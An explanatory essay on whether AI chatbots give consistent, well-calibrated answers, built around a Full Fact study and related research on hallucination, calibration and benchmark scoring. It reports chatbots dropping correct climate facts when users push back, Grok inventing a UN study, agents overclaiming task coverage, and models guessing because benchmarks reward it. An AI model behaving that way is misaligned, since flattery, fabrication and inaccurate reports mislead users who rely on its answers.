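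Another approach is to measure what people know after using a chatbot, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did for political information. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* estimates that around one in eight UK voters turned to chatbots for answers around the 2024 general election, and reports little evidence that using one made people less informed. This is reassuring about the average voter, but someone can learn something overall and still get the one fact they need wrong, such as which forms of ID a polling station will accept.

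## Consistency: why the same question gets different answers

A voter who asks a chatbot which forms of ID a polling station accepts should get the same answer on Sunday as on Monday, unless the rules have changed. Full Fact compared chatbots' answers across different days and different wordings of a question, and reported clear inconsistencies in only a few cases.

In one of these cases, a model stopped giving a coherent answer. If this means that the text no longer made sense, it may be the least harmful kind of inconsistency. Readers can see that something has gone wrong and ask again, but they would have no such warning if a fluent answer gave last year's charge.

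### What counts as the same answer

Full Fact requires "materially" the same answer, so a chatbot can change its wording. "The charge is £50 a year" and "Residents of Eastmere pay an annual fee of £50" are the same answer. But "The charge is £50 a year" and "The charge is £50 a year, or nothing if you receive council tax support" differ in substance, even though they give the same figure. A resident who receives the support might pay £50 or nothing, depending on which answer they read.

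A reasonable test is whether the change would lead a reader to do or believe something different, and a single word can be enough. *NewsBench* (2026), a paper on the news benchmark of the same name, gives the example of a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Changing "all" to "some" would make the claim true.

The test is harder to apply to contested subjects. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes three answers Grok gave about climate change over several days. The first said that the immediacy of the problem "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". A few days later, Grok repeated the point and criticized "extreme rhetoric on both sides". The third answer added that farming, infrastructure, economies and vulnerable species face the most immediate risks. A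 lenient annotator could call this one position with a shifting emphasis, but a stricter one might object that the second answer suggests the alarm is overdone, while the third lists what is in danger.

*NewsBench* also found relatively low agreement among experts on whether claims were true, and needed its top tier of experts to settle the final labels. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ over whether the evidence supported "most". Full Fact's "handful" therefore depends partly on how strict its annotators were, and a borderline case like Grok's three answers might not count as a clear failure.

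### Consistent answers can be wrong

A chatbot that is always wrong can be more consistent than one that is usually right. Suppose Eastmere charges £50. If a chatbot gives the price as £45 every day, its answers always match but are always wrong. Another chatbot gives £50 on nine days out of ten and £45 on the tenth. It is right 90% of the time, but two of its answers picked at random will match only about 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

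A tester can still use inconsistency to detect errors without knowing the right answer. If two answers to a factual question contradict each other, at least one is wrong, unless the facts changed in between. But consistency doesn't show that answers are right, because 70 identical answers may all contain the same mistake.

Two chatbots can each answer a question the same way every time and still contradict each other. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), researchers measured both consistency and agreement by having three models label arguments, with three attempts at each item. Each model gave the same label on all three attempts for 81% to 89% of the items. When the researchers compared each model's most common label, all three models agreed on 79% of the items. The researchers note that these figures measure how consistently the models applied the labels, not whether the labels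 were correct.

### Why an identical question gets different answers

One cause is the random choice of words, which developers control with a setting called temperature. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

If a model gives "50" a probability of 90%, "45" 8% and one other figure the remaining 2%, then at a temperature of 1 it writes the old £45 charge 8% of the time. At 0.5, that falls to 0.8%, and it approaches zero as the temperature does.

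Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only if the most likely answer is right. If most of the training text is old, the model might give the outdated answer "45" a probability of 60% and the correct answer "50" a probability of 40%. It would then be right about 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, but almost never at a temperature near zero.

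Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero because of the way servers do arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant figures adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

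Servers process many people's questions together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the model adds numbers, which slightly changes the results. When two words are almost equally likely, that small difference can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The answer one person gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

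Web search can make a much bigger difference. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to judge 1,000 claims with and without web search, and the verdicts differed on a quarter of them. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation between attempts, but a chatbot that searches one day and relies on its training the next clearly could contradict itself. Even one that always searches may find different pages each time, because search engines reorder their results and websites publish new material, as Full Fact did during its trial.

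A company can also replace the model behind a chatbot, or edit its hidden instructions, without changing the product's name. Scientific American reported that Grok's answers about climate change shifted with a new version of the model. Testers can reduce this problem by requesting a fixed version through the API, if the company offers one. But they would face the objection to API testing that OpenAI and Google raised about the trial.

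### Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday

Any of these causes can produce the pair of answers in Full Fact's title. The error may have been due to chance and could return on Tuesday. The chatbot may have improved permanently, or it may have found a bad page on Sunday and a better one on Monday. It might take two weeks of answers, rather than two answers, to tell these explanations apart. In this invented record, R is a right answer and W a wrong one, and each week runs from Monday to Sunday.

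| Explanation | First week | Second week | Further evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | R R W R R R W | R R R R W R R | Asking several times on one day produces both answers |
| Lasting correction | W W W W W W W | R R R R R R R | The wrong answer doesn't come back |
| Temporarily changed source | R R R R W W W | R R R R R R R | The cited pages change on the same days as the answers |

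All three chatbots are wrong on the first Sunday and right the next day. Chance would typically produce scattered errors like those in the top row. The middle row is very hard to explain by chance, because if seven wrong answers and seven right ones fell in random order, all the wrong ones would come first only once in 3,432 times. The bottom row is less decisive, since three errors in 14 days would fall on consecutive days about 3% of the time by chance. A tester looking through 110 runs should expect a few such clusters even if nothing has changed, which is why a record of the cited pages is valuable.

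A lasting correction can come from a new source or a new model. If Eastmere council updates its website, several chatbots that search the web may start giving the right charge at about the same time, while their answers to other questions stay the same. An update to one company's model is more likely to change that chatbot's answers to many questions without affecting other companies' chatbots. The answers Full Fact collected daily from several chatbots could show either pattern.

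How harshly to judge the chatbot depends on why its answer changed. Full Fact's definition of consistency requires the same answer over time, so a strict reading would penalise a chatbot for correcting itself, even though the correction helps its users. It would be more sensible to count the Sunday answer as a factual error and the change as an improvement.

A chatbot that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong some of the time, because the correct answer can change. Suppose Eastmere's charge rises from £45 to £50 on a Monday, and a chatbot that has read about the rise in advance says on both Sunday and Monday that the current charge is £50. That answer is wrong on Sunday, when the charge is still £45. The chatbot should say £45 on Sunday and £50 on Monday.

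### How often a rare error shows up

Asking the same question every day is especially useful for finding rare errors. If a chatbot has a 2% chance of answering a question wrongly each day, and the days are independent, a 70-day test has a 76% chance of catching the error, compared with 2% for a one-day test. A 95% chance would take 149 days.

If each of Full Fact's 110 runs had a 2% daily chance of error, about 83 would contain at least one wrong answer. The charity reported only a handful of clear consistency failures. Its annotators may have overlooked or forgiven isolated slips, or marked only some of the days. Or most questions may get very stable answers while a few get unstable ones.

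*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) provides some evidence for such a split. The study used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 774 reports by AI agents that had not covered all the files in their task. Claude decided whether each report admitted the gap, left it out or claimed full coverage. It judged each report eight times, using exactly the same material, and gave the same verdict every time for 705 of them (91%).

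On average, 2.3% of the verdicts differed from the most common one for that case. But all of those differences came from 69 cases, where about two in eight verdicts differed. A low average can therefore hide a small number of questions on which the answer often changes, even when most answers are stable.

If Full Fact's chatbots behaved the same way, about ten of the 110 runs would be unstable, which is much closer to a handful than to 83. The comparison is rough because Claude was choosing among three verdicts on fixed material, with no changes in search results or model. Still, an average error rate is of limited use to someone who has one question and needs to know whether the answer to it is unstable. They could ask it again in a few new conversations. Conflicting answers would be a good reason to check elsewhere, though matching answers wouldn't prove the chatbot right.

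### When five models judge the same claim

Another way to look for instability is to put one question to several models. Jordanov did this in May 2026 for Lenz, a fact-checking platform, using 1,000 claims its users had recently submitted. He asked five AI systems to label each claim True, Mostly True, Misleading or False. The systems were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro, the same Gemini model with web search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which also searches the web.

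The five systems disagreed on 672 of the claims, or 67%. On 34% of the claims, two verdicts were at least two steps apart on the scale, and on 21% at least one system answered True while another answered False. Jordanov argues that only one label can be correct for each claim, so any disagreement means at least one system chose wrongly.

This argument depends on the labels having clear and separate meanings, but the prompt did not define them. In the Hacker News discussion of kostaj's post *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, the user simonw objected that the labels "mostly true" and "misleading" weakened the result, especially as the prompt banned explanations. His example was the claim that all almonds grow in California, which four systems called False and Claude called Misleading. The systems seem to have disagreed more about the labels than about where almonds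 grow.

Some statements fit two labels. "Eastmere has raised its garden waste charge by 11%" is true, but it might mislead someone who doesn't know that the rise was £5 a year. One model could label it True and another Misleading based on the same facts, and Jordanov's scale would put those labels two steps apart.

Jordanov's own figures suggest that the objection is serious. Gemini without search chose True or False for 94% of the claims, while Claude did so for only 55% and used the middle labels for the rest. That difference alone meant the two models had to disagree on at least 39% of the claims, and they actually disagreed on 47%. Jordanov acknowledges that the data can't show how much of such disagreement comes from how the models use the labels and how much from how they judge the claims.

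People also find these labels difficult. Jordanov cites AVeriTeC, a collection of 4,568 fact-checked claims whose human annotators agreed on verdicts with a kappa of 0.619. His five systems scored 0.639 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. This makes the 67% much less surprising, but it doesn't show that models agree as well as people do, because the claims and measures differ.

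A lack of web search may explain better than ambiguous labels why 21% of claims received both a True and a False verdict. Three of the five systems could not search the web, although many of the claims concerned recent events. The prompt offered no way to answer "I don't know", so a model with no relevant information had to guess.

Lenz repeated the test in August with newer models, web search for all five and a short definition of each label. In this second *Beyond Benchmarks* study, the models disagreed on 63% of 997 claims, almost as many as before. But only 3% of the claims received both True and False, and a further 8% received verdicts one step short of opposite. The researchers also chose new claims, added a fifth label and asked the models to reason before answering, so the results don't show which change reduced the opposite verdicts. The large fall still suggests that the 21% came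 largely from the design of the first test.

Neither study measures consistency in Full Fact's sense. Each model gave one verdict per claim, so some of the apparent disagreement between models may be variation that would also appear if one model judged the same claim twice. The studies better show what happens when someone asks a second chatbot to check the first. The two will often differ over how to describe a claim, but if they can search the web, they will seldom flatly contradict each other.

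### When the user changes the wording, or objects

The second half of Full Fact's definition concerns questions "asked in different ways". "How much is garden waste collection in Eastmere?" and "Is garden waste collection in Eastmere still £45?" can be answered with the same fact. But the second question includes the old figure in the text the model uses to predict its answer, which may make the model more likely to reply "45".

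Information about the user can also change a chatbot's answers. In a test by the campaign group Global Witness, reported by The Nerve, researchers posed as one of two invented people and asked three chatbots about climate change. "April Peters", who trusted scientists and mainstream news, got reasonably balanced and reliable answers from all three. Grok and ChatGPT gave very different answers to "Harry Smith", a vaccine sceptic. Adjusting an explanation to suit the reader is often helpful, but Grok also invented a UN study when asked about net zero.

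Accuracy also varies with the language of the question. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London (UCL) tested models on climate questions in 13 languages for a report they presented on 16 November 2026. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, and 78.3% in Swahili, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). If the questions were the same in each language, the models must have answered at least a tenth of them correctly in English but incorrectly in Swahili.

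UNESCO and UCL also tested what happens when a user disputes a correct answer. They first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented invented evidence. All 15 models in this test abandoned some correct answers. Some agreed with falsehoods, including that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of global warming. Das (2026) reported in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

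Two reports of the UNESCO study describe one of its figures differently. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, wrote that eight out of ten models changed their responses when users mildly disagreed or introduced invented claims. According to the UN News account carried by Global Issues, roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement.

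Kitson puts accuracy on neutral questions at 90%. If a typical model started there and fell 33 points, it lost about 37% of its correct answers in all, and about 29% after a single objection. Most correct answers would have survived even the invented evidence. That is much better than losing eight in ten, but losing nearly three in ten after a remark like "I don't think that is right" is still bad.

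Users are sometimes right, so a chatbot should change its answer when they offer good evidence. Even invented evidence can deserve some weight if the model can't check it, though it shouldn't outweigh what is known about carbon dioxide. The reversals at the first sign of disagreement are the hardest to defend, because a bare objection contains almost no new information. According to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026), UNESCO attributes this pattern, which researchers call sycophancy, to training that rewards agreement with users.

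A test that asks a question once a day and records only the first reply can't show whether a chatbot will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The chatbot could correctly say on all 70 days that garden waste collection in Eastmere costs £50. But if a resident who half-remembers last year's bill objects that it is £45, the chatbot might apologise and agree.

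## Confidence: when a certain tone is unwarranted

A chatbot that gives in to a mistaken resident and changes its answer from £50 to £45 may sound equally sure of both figures. In its subtitle, Full Fact accuses chatbots of having a "confidence problem". Whether that is fair depends on how certain their answers sound, how much probability the models assigned to those answers, and how often such answers are true.

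### Tone, probability and truth

Expressed confidence is how certain an answer sounds to its reader. "The charge is £50" is a flat statement, meaning it has no hedge, and it sounds certain. "The charge is probably £50, but councils often change it in April" sounds much less certain because it contains a hedge.

The reader never sees the model's internal probability. In the earlier Eastmere example it was 90% for "50", but the sentence would have looked the same at 55%. The probability also applies to a particular wording rather than to the fact it expresses. A model might give 60% to "£50" and another 30% to "fifty pounds", so its probability for the claim is the sum over every possible wording. For a longer answer, nobody can calculate the full sum. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, that there may be exponentially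 many ways to phrase a correct response.

Neither the tone nor the probability shows how often such answers are true. A model trained mostly on text from before Eastmere's price rise might give "£45" a probability of 95% and be wrong every time it gives that answer.

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. A bare date sounds certain, but the changing answers suggest that no date had a high probability.

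### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated certainty and how often the statements are true. It is usually illustrated with a weather forecaster. A weak test checks whether her average forecast matches the share of days on which it rains. Kalai and colleagues credit the statistician A. P. Dawid with a stricter test, which requires that for every probability t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days when she forecasts t. Suppose it rains on seven of the ten days when she forecasts 90%, and on nine of the ten days when she forecasts 70%. She passes the first test because her average forecast and the overall share of rainy days are both 80%, but she fails Dawid's because neither forecast matches how often it rained on those days.

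Under Dawid's test, about 80% of the answers a chatbot calls 80% certain should be true. If fewer are true, the chatbot is overconfident.

The Brier score is a common measure of how good such probabilities are. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Always being certain and right scores 0, always saying 50% scores 0.25, and always being certain and wrong scores 1.

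Suppose three invented chatbots answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 80 right.

| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on every answer | No | 0.20 |
| 80% on every answer | Yes | 0.16 |
| 90% on 80 answers (72 right) and 40% on 20 answers (8 right) | Yes | 0.12 |

The chatbot that always claims 100% loses a full point on each of its 20 errors. Claiming 80% every time improves the score by 0.04, which is the square of the 20-point gap between stated and actual reliability. A chatbot that always says 80% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. The chatbot in the bottom row is equally well calibrated and also shows which answers are more likely to be wrong.

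Chatbots usually answer in sentences rather than percentages, so a tester has to decide how much certainty an unhedged sentence conveys, or ask readers. The test also needs many questions, because even a perfectly calibrated speaker who is 95% sure of each of 22 unrelated answers will get two or more wrong about 30% of the time.

### From two conflicting answers to a confidence problem

Full Fact's introduction doesn't spell out how inconsistency would show overconfidence, but the title and subtitle together suggest an argument like this:

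1. The correct answer did not change between Sunday and Monday.
2. The chatbot's answers on the two days contradict each other.
3. It stated both of them flatly.
4. So at least one flat statement was false.
5. So the chatbot has a confidence problem.

Step 4 follows when the premises hold, but they won't hold for every inconsistency. The charge may have changed overnight, or one reply may have given no figure. Someone also has to check both answers for hedges.

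Step 5 does not follow from step 4, because anyone who makes enough unhedged statements will get some of them wrong. Suppose a chatbot never hedges and is right 95% of the time. If it answers the same 22 questions every day for 70 days, it gives 1,540 answers, of which about 77 are wrong. If the errors fall at random, about ten of them will occur on a Sunday and be followed by the right answer on Monday. Full Fact could report all of these pairs, and the chatbot would still be overconfident only if an unhedged statement implies more than 95% reliability.

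Whether a chatbot is overconfident depends on how much certainty a flat statement implies. In ordinary speech, someone who says that the bus leaves at ten is claiming to have good grounds for it, not to be infallible. If flat statements implied complete certainty, everyone who has ever made one that was wrong would be overconfident, including the council's helpline staff, and the charge against chatbots would lose most of its force. A tester could reasonably set the standard at 95%, or higher for questions where an error might make someone lose their vote, but would need to choose it before looking at the results.

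Given a standard, the error rate among unhedged answers would show whether a chatbot is overconfident. It would also help to know whether the chatbot hedges more often when it is wrong. Here are two versions of the invented chatbot, which now hedge some of their answers. Each gives 1,463 right answers and 77 wrong ones.

| | Hedges regardless of accuracy | Hedges more when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a hedge | 146 (10%) | 146 (10%) |
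| Wrong answers with a hedge | 8 (10%) | 54 (70%) |
| Error rate among flat answers | 5% | 1.7% |
| Error rate among hedged answers | 5% | 27% |

Both versions are equally accurate and hedge on the same number of right answers. But someone who double-checked only the hedged answers would catch 54 of the 77 errors with one version and 8 with the other.

Full Fact's introduction gives no overall error rate or count of hedged answers, and refers readers to the appendix for the full analysis. If the annotators recorded hedging for each answer when they marked transparency, anyone could work out both figures from those records. The introduction does describe errors where readers needed a hedge and got none, such as outdated figures that chatbots presented as current. To tell whether a chatbot's hedges are informative, we would also need to know how often it hedged when it was right.

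Asking the same question every day gives better evidence about whether a flat tone is warranted. Suppose a charge stays the same for 70 days, but a chatbot says flatly on 42 of them that it is £50 and on the other 28 that it is £45. At most one figure can be right, so at most 60% of the answers are true, whatever caused the variation. That makes the flat tone hard to justify.

In general, accuracy on a question can't exceed the share of the most common answer. A single conflicting pair proves much less, because if 69 of the 70 answers agree, accuracy could still be as high as 99%.

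A developer could use this kind of variation too. Kalai and colleagues cite research on detecting hallucinations from contradictions between a model's answers to related questions, and other research on signals of uncertainty in a model's internal workings. A system can therefore contain usable evidence of doubt that its answer doesn't express. I think "confidence problem" is a fair description for questions on which answers vary a lot, but Full Fact's "handful" of clear consistency failures suggests that there were few such questions.

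But a consistency test will miss the worst overconfidence, which is when a chatbot gives the same wrong answer every day without hedging. Its 70 errors on that one question are nearly as many as the 95% speaker makes on all 22 questions.

### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain flat errors in two parts, which correspond to two stages of training.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, but some facts follow no pattern it could learn. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's. The researchers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which estimates how likely the next item is to be new from the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

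A model can make these errors while its internal probabilities are well calibrated. It might reasonably give each possible birthday a probability of 1 in 365 for a person it has never read about. The software then picks a date, and the reader sees "7 March" without its probability.

Their general theorem connects writing true statements with recognising them. If a model's probabilities are used to separate valid statements from plausible errors in an even mix of the two, the model will generate errors at least roughly twice as often as it missorts statements. If it missorts 10%, at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong. The exact bound subtracts a term for miscalibration and another that is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones.

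Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucinations are still avoidable, since a system with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else. But such a system would fail at pretraining, where the task is to match the full range of human text.

The theory explains inventions better than outdated answers, because it assumes that the training text contains no errors. *Innovation*, a 2026 paper that builds on an earlier version of the theory, notes that the earlier version defines a "fact" as any statement that belongs to the range of documents the model learns from, whether or not it is true. Eastmere's £45 charge could remain a "fact" in this sense long after the council had raised it.

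Developers then train the model further, partly to stop it from stating falsehoods, but this can weaken its calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts of how GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, performed on multiple-choice questions. Its probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred answers, and matched it less closely afterwards.

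The researchers think guessing survives this stage because of how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that could be right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", even a guess at someone's birthday with a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide that answer might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. On most leaderboards, a model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain.

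The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but how much benchmark scores influence what developers train their models to do is an empirical question. A developer that cares about hallucination can always penalise guessing in its own training.

### What a penalty for errors would change

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

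A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper prints 2, but a 2-point penalty would put the threshold at two-thirds.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, right-or-wrong marking | Expected score, 3-point penalty |
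|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" scores 0 under both ordinary marking and the penalty system. A model that gives Eastmere's £50 charge a probability of 90% should answer under either system. A model split 60% to 40% between two figures should guess under ordinary marking but decline to answer under the penalty.

Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution varies between tests. If a benchmark doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a cautious model may do well on one test and badly on another. A model that is told the threshold can do well at every level by declining to answer whenever its confidence is lower. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for percentages. Full Fact could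 do this by asking each of its questions twice, once with a 50% threshold and once with a 90% threshold. A chatbot that gave the same answers both times would be ignoring the instruction, unless it was at least 90% sure of everything.

The researchers also want these penalties in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh the many others that reward guessing. Two months later, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI models, similarly complained that marking without a penalty gives models and their developers a reason to attempt every question. Some tests have since changed. Humanity's Last Exam was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know", but Artificial Analysis now uses a multiple-choice version with an option to decline.

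Developers can also reward accurate confidence during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025), which Kalai and colleagues cite, describes a way to do this. The model states a confidence q with each answer. Its score is o, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the Brier penalty (q − o)². If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence earns 0.20 points on average, and stating 60% earns 0.36. The model scores highest on average when it gives the answer most likely to be right and states the true chance that it is right.

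However, penalties only discourage a model from answering when it thinks its answer is unlikely to be right, so they do little at first about an outdated figure that it considers 95% likely to be correct. Web search can correct such a figure, but Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis built the AA-Omniscience benchmark to measure guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from authoritative academic and industry sources. The version in use since October 2026 has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Each model answers every question once, in its own words and without tools such as web search.

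On the benchmark's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm defines the hallucination rate as:

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Correct answers don't appear in this formula. If a model gets 65 of 100 questions right, gets 21 wrong and declines 14, its hallucination rate is 21/35, or 60%, although it answered only 21% of the questions wrongly. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to get a question right, but it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false.

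Hallucination rates differ widely between models. In late October they were 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. These appear to be the newest figures for leading models. The firm's next release article, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), gives no hallucination rate for that model.

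Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize refusals. Together, these figures give an estimate of the share of all questions each model got wrong. The last column leaves out partial answers.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly | Accuracy when it answers |
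|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | 17% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 69% | 68% | 22% | 76% |

The argument about confidence depends on the error rate among unhedged answers, and the last column is the closest measure of it. When Opus 5.5 answered, it was wrong about one time in five, compared with about one in 25 for Argon. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the results page, but its net score implies that it also guessed more than the others in the table. GPT-6.2 Astra is missing because the November article reports only that its accuracy was second to Claude Fable 5.2's, without giving the figure.

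These numbers don't apply to Full Fact's questions. The benchmark's questions are hard, the models could not look anything up, and the scoring depends on whether a model answered rather than on how sure it sounded. A chatbot that searches the web for a benefit rate might be wrong much less often. The benchmark does show that leading models differ greatly in how readily they answer when they are likely to be wrong, so it is too broad to say that "AI chatbots" are overconfident.

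The hallucination rate can also mislead. Suppose a model gets 65 questions right and 17 wrong, and declines 18. Its rate is 49%, because it answered 17 of the 35 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, it makes no new errors, but its rate rises to 68%, or 17 of 25.

At the other extreme, a model can get a very low rate by declining to answer almost every question. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate on the benchmark, 1%. The model's name suggests that it has about a billion internal numbers, which would make it far smaller than any leading model. A low rate is of little use unless the model also answers many questions correctly.

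Artificial Analysis takes account of both in its Intelligence Index, which ranks models on nine benchmarks. In the October version, AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). These weights create a hidden confidence threshold. For a model with accuracy a and hallucination rate H, one more attempt at a question it would otherwise decline raises its expected score only if its chance of being right is above:

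1 / (3 − 2a − H)

This comes to 50% for Argon and about 58% for Carbon. Wild guessing therefore no longer helps on this part of the index, but most of the other benchmarks still reward only success, so the incentives have only partly changed.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the gains that Argon, released by Google in September, made on the previous version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations. This fits the view that scoring can shape models, since a developer can now climb a prominent ranking by making its model guess less, but it doesn't establish that Google reduced hallucinations because of the ranking.

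### When caution costs too much

A chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. The same trade-off appears on a smaller scale in the Gemini models. For every 100 questions, Carbon gives ten more right answers than Argon, but also two or three more wrong ones. Carbon's extra answers are worth having unless a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good.

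Opus 5.5 gives about seven more right answers than Carbon and 13 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. This may be true for someone collecting ideas they will check anyway, but it is unlikely for a voter asking which ID to bring, because a wrong answer could mean being turned away.

A chatbot that declines to answer a civic question can still help by sending the user to the right official page. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and a good referral earns v points. The chatbot should then answer only if its chance of being right is above (k + v)/(k + 1). If k is 3, the threshold is 75% when a referral earns nothing and 87.5% when it earns half a point.

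Referring people to an official page helps less if they can't understand it, which may be why they asked a chatbot. An overly cautious chatbot would serve these users worst. For now, though, too little caution seems more common on questions of this kind, since the ODI found that models seldom decline to answer.

Blanket warnings are a poor compromise. A warning under every answer that AI can make mistakes is like the hypothetical chatbot that claimed 80% confidence each time. It may be accurate on average, but it doesn't help readers identify which answers to check, and they may not notice it at all.

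A good hedge is specific enough to help the user. Kalai and colleagues mention leaving out doubtful details and asking questions as alternatives to "I don't know", and give "Sometime in autumn" as a better answer than an invented date. They also warn that exact probabilities can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". A chatbot could say that Eastmere's charge was £50 in April 2026 and that the council reviews it every spring. If a rule differs between the UK's nations, the chatbot could ask where the user lives.

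Full Fact's own marking could encourage guessing or indiscriminate hedging. If a refusal and a wrong answer both fail on factuality, a chatbot gains by guessing, as it does on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The transparency criterion counters this by giving credit for communicating uncertainty, but an annotator who looks at one answer at a time can't tell whether the chatbot hedges everything in the same way. Full Fact could guard against this by reporting separately how often each chatbot hedged its right answers and its wrong ones.

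## Out-of-date answers, and answers true in only part of the UK

Residents of Eastmere paid £45 for garden waste collection until April 2026. A chatbot that quotes that figure in October is giving an out-of-date answer. It makes a similar mistake if it quotes Eastmere's charge to someone in the next town. In both cases, the answer doesn't say when or where the charge applies, so the reader assumes it applies to them now.

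Full Fact found that some answers relied on figures or policies that had since been replaced, with no warning to the reader. Where rules differ between the UK's four nations, several models gave one broad answer that left out the exceptions. Full Fact stresses that outdated answers have real consequences when they concern people's rights or entitlements, and the same is true of answers for the wrong nation.

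These errors can be harder to catch than made-up answers. A search for a savings product that a chatbot invented will find nothing, but someone who checks the £45 charge may find the council's own 2025 notice and feel reassured.

### How an answer goes out of date

A model's knowledge cutoff usually falls well before its release. OpenAI lists 30 September 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-5, ten months before it released the model in August 2025. Full Fact was still asking ChatGPT 5 questions in mid-2026, about 21 months after the cutoff.

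The time since a model's cutoff matters more for facts that change often. If a charge changes every April, the training data of a model with a cutoff eight months ago will lack the latest change on about two days in three. If the cutoff was more than a year ago, the data will always lack it. For a rule that changes at random about once in ten years, the chance of a change within g years of the cutoff is 1 − e^(−g/10), or 16% for 21 months. A model's information on benefit rates and council charges is therefore much more likely to be out of date than its information on most laws.

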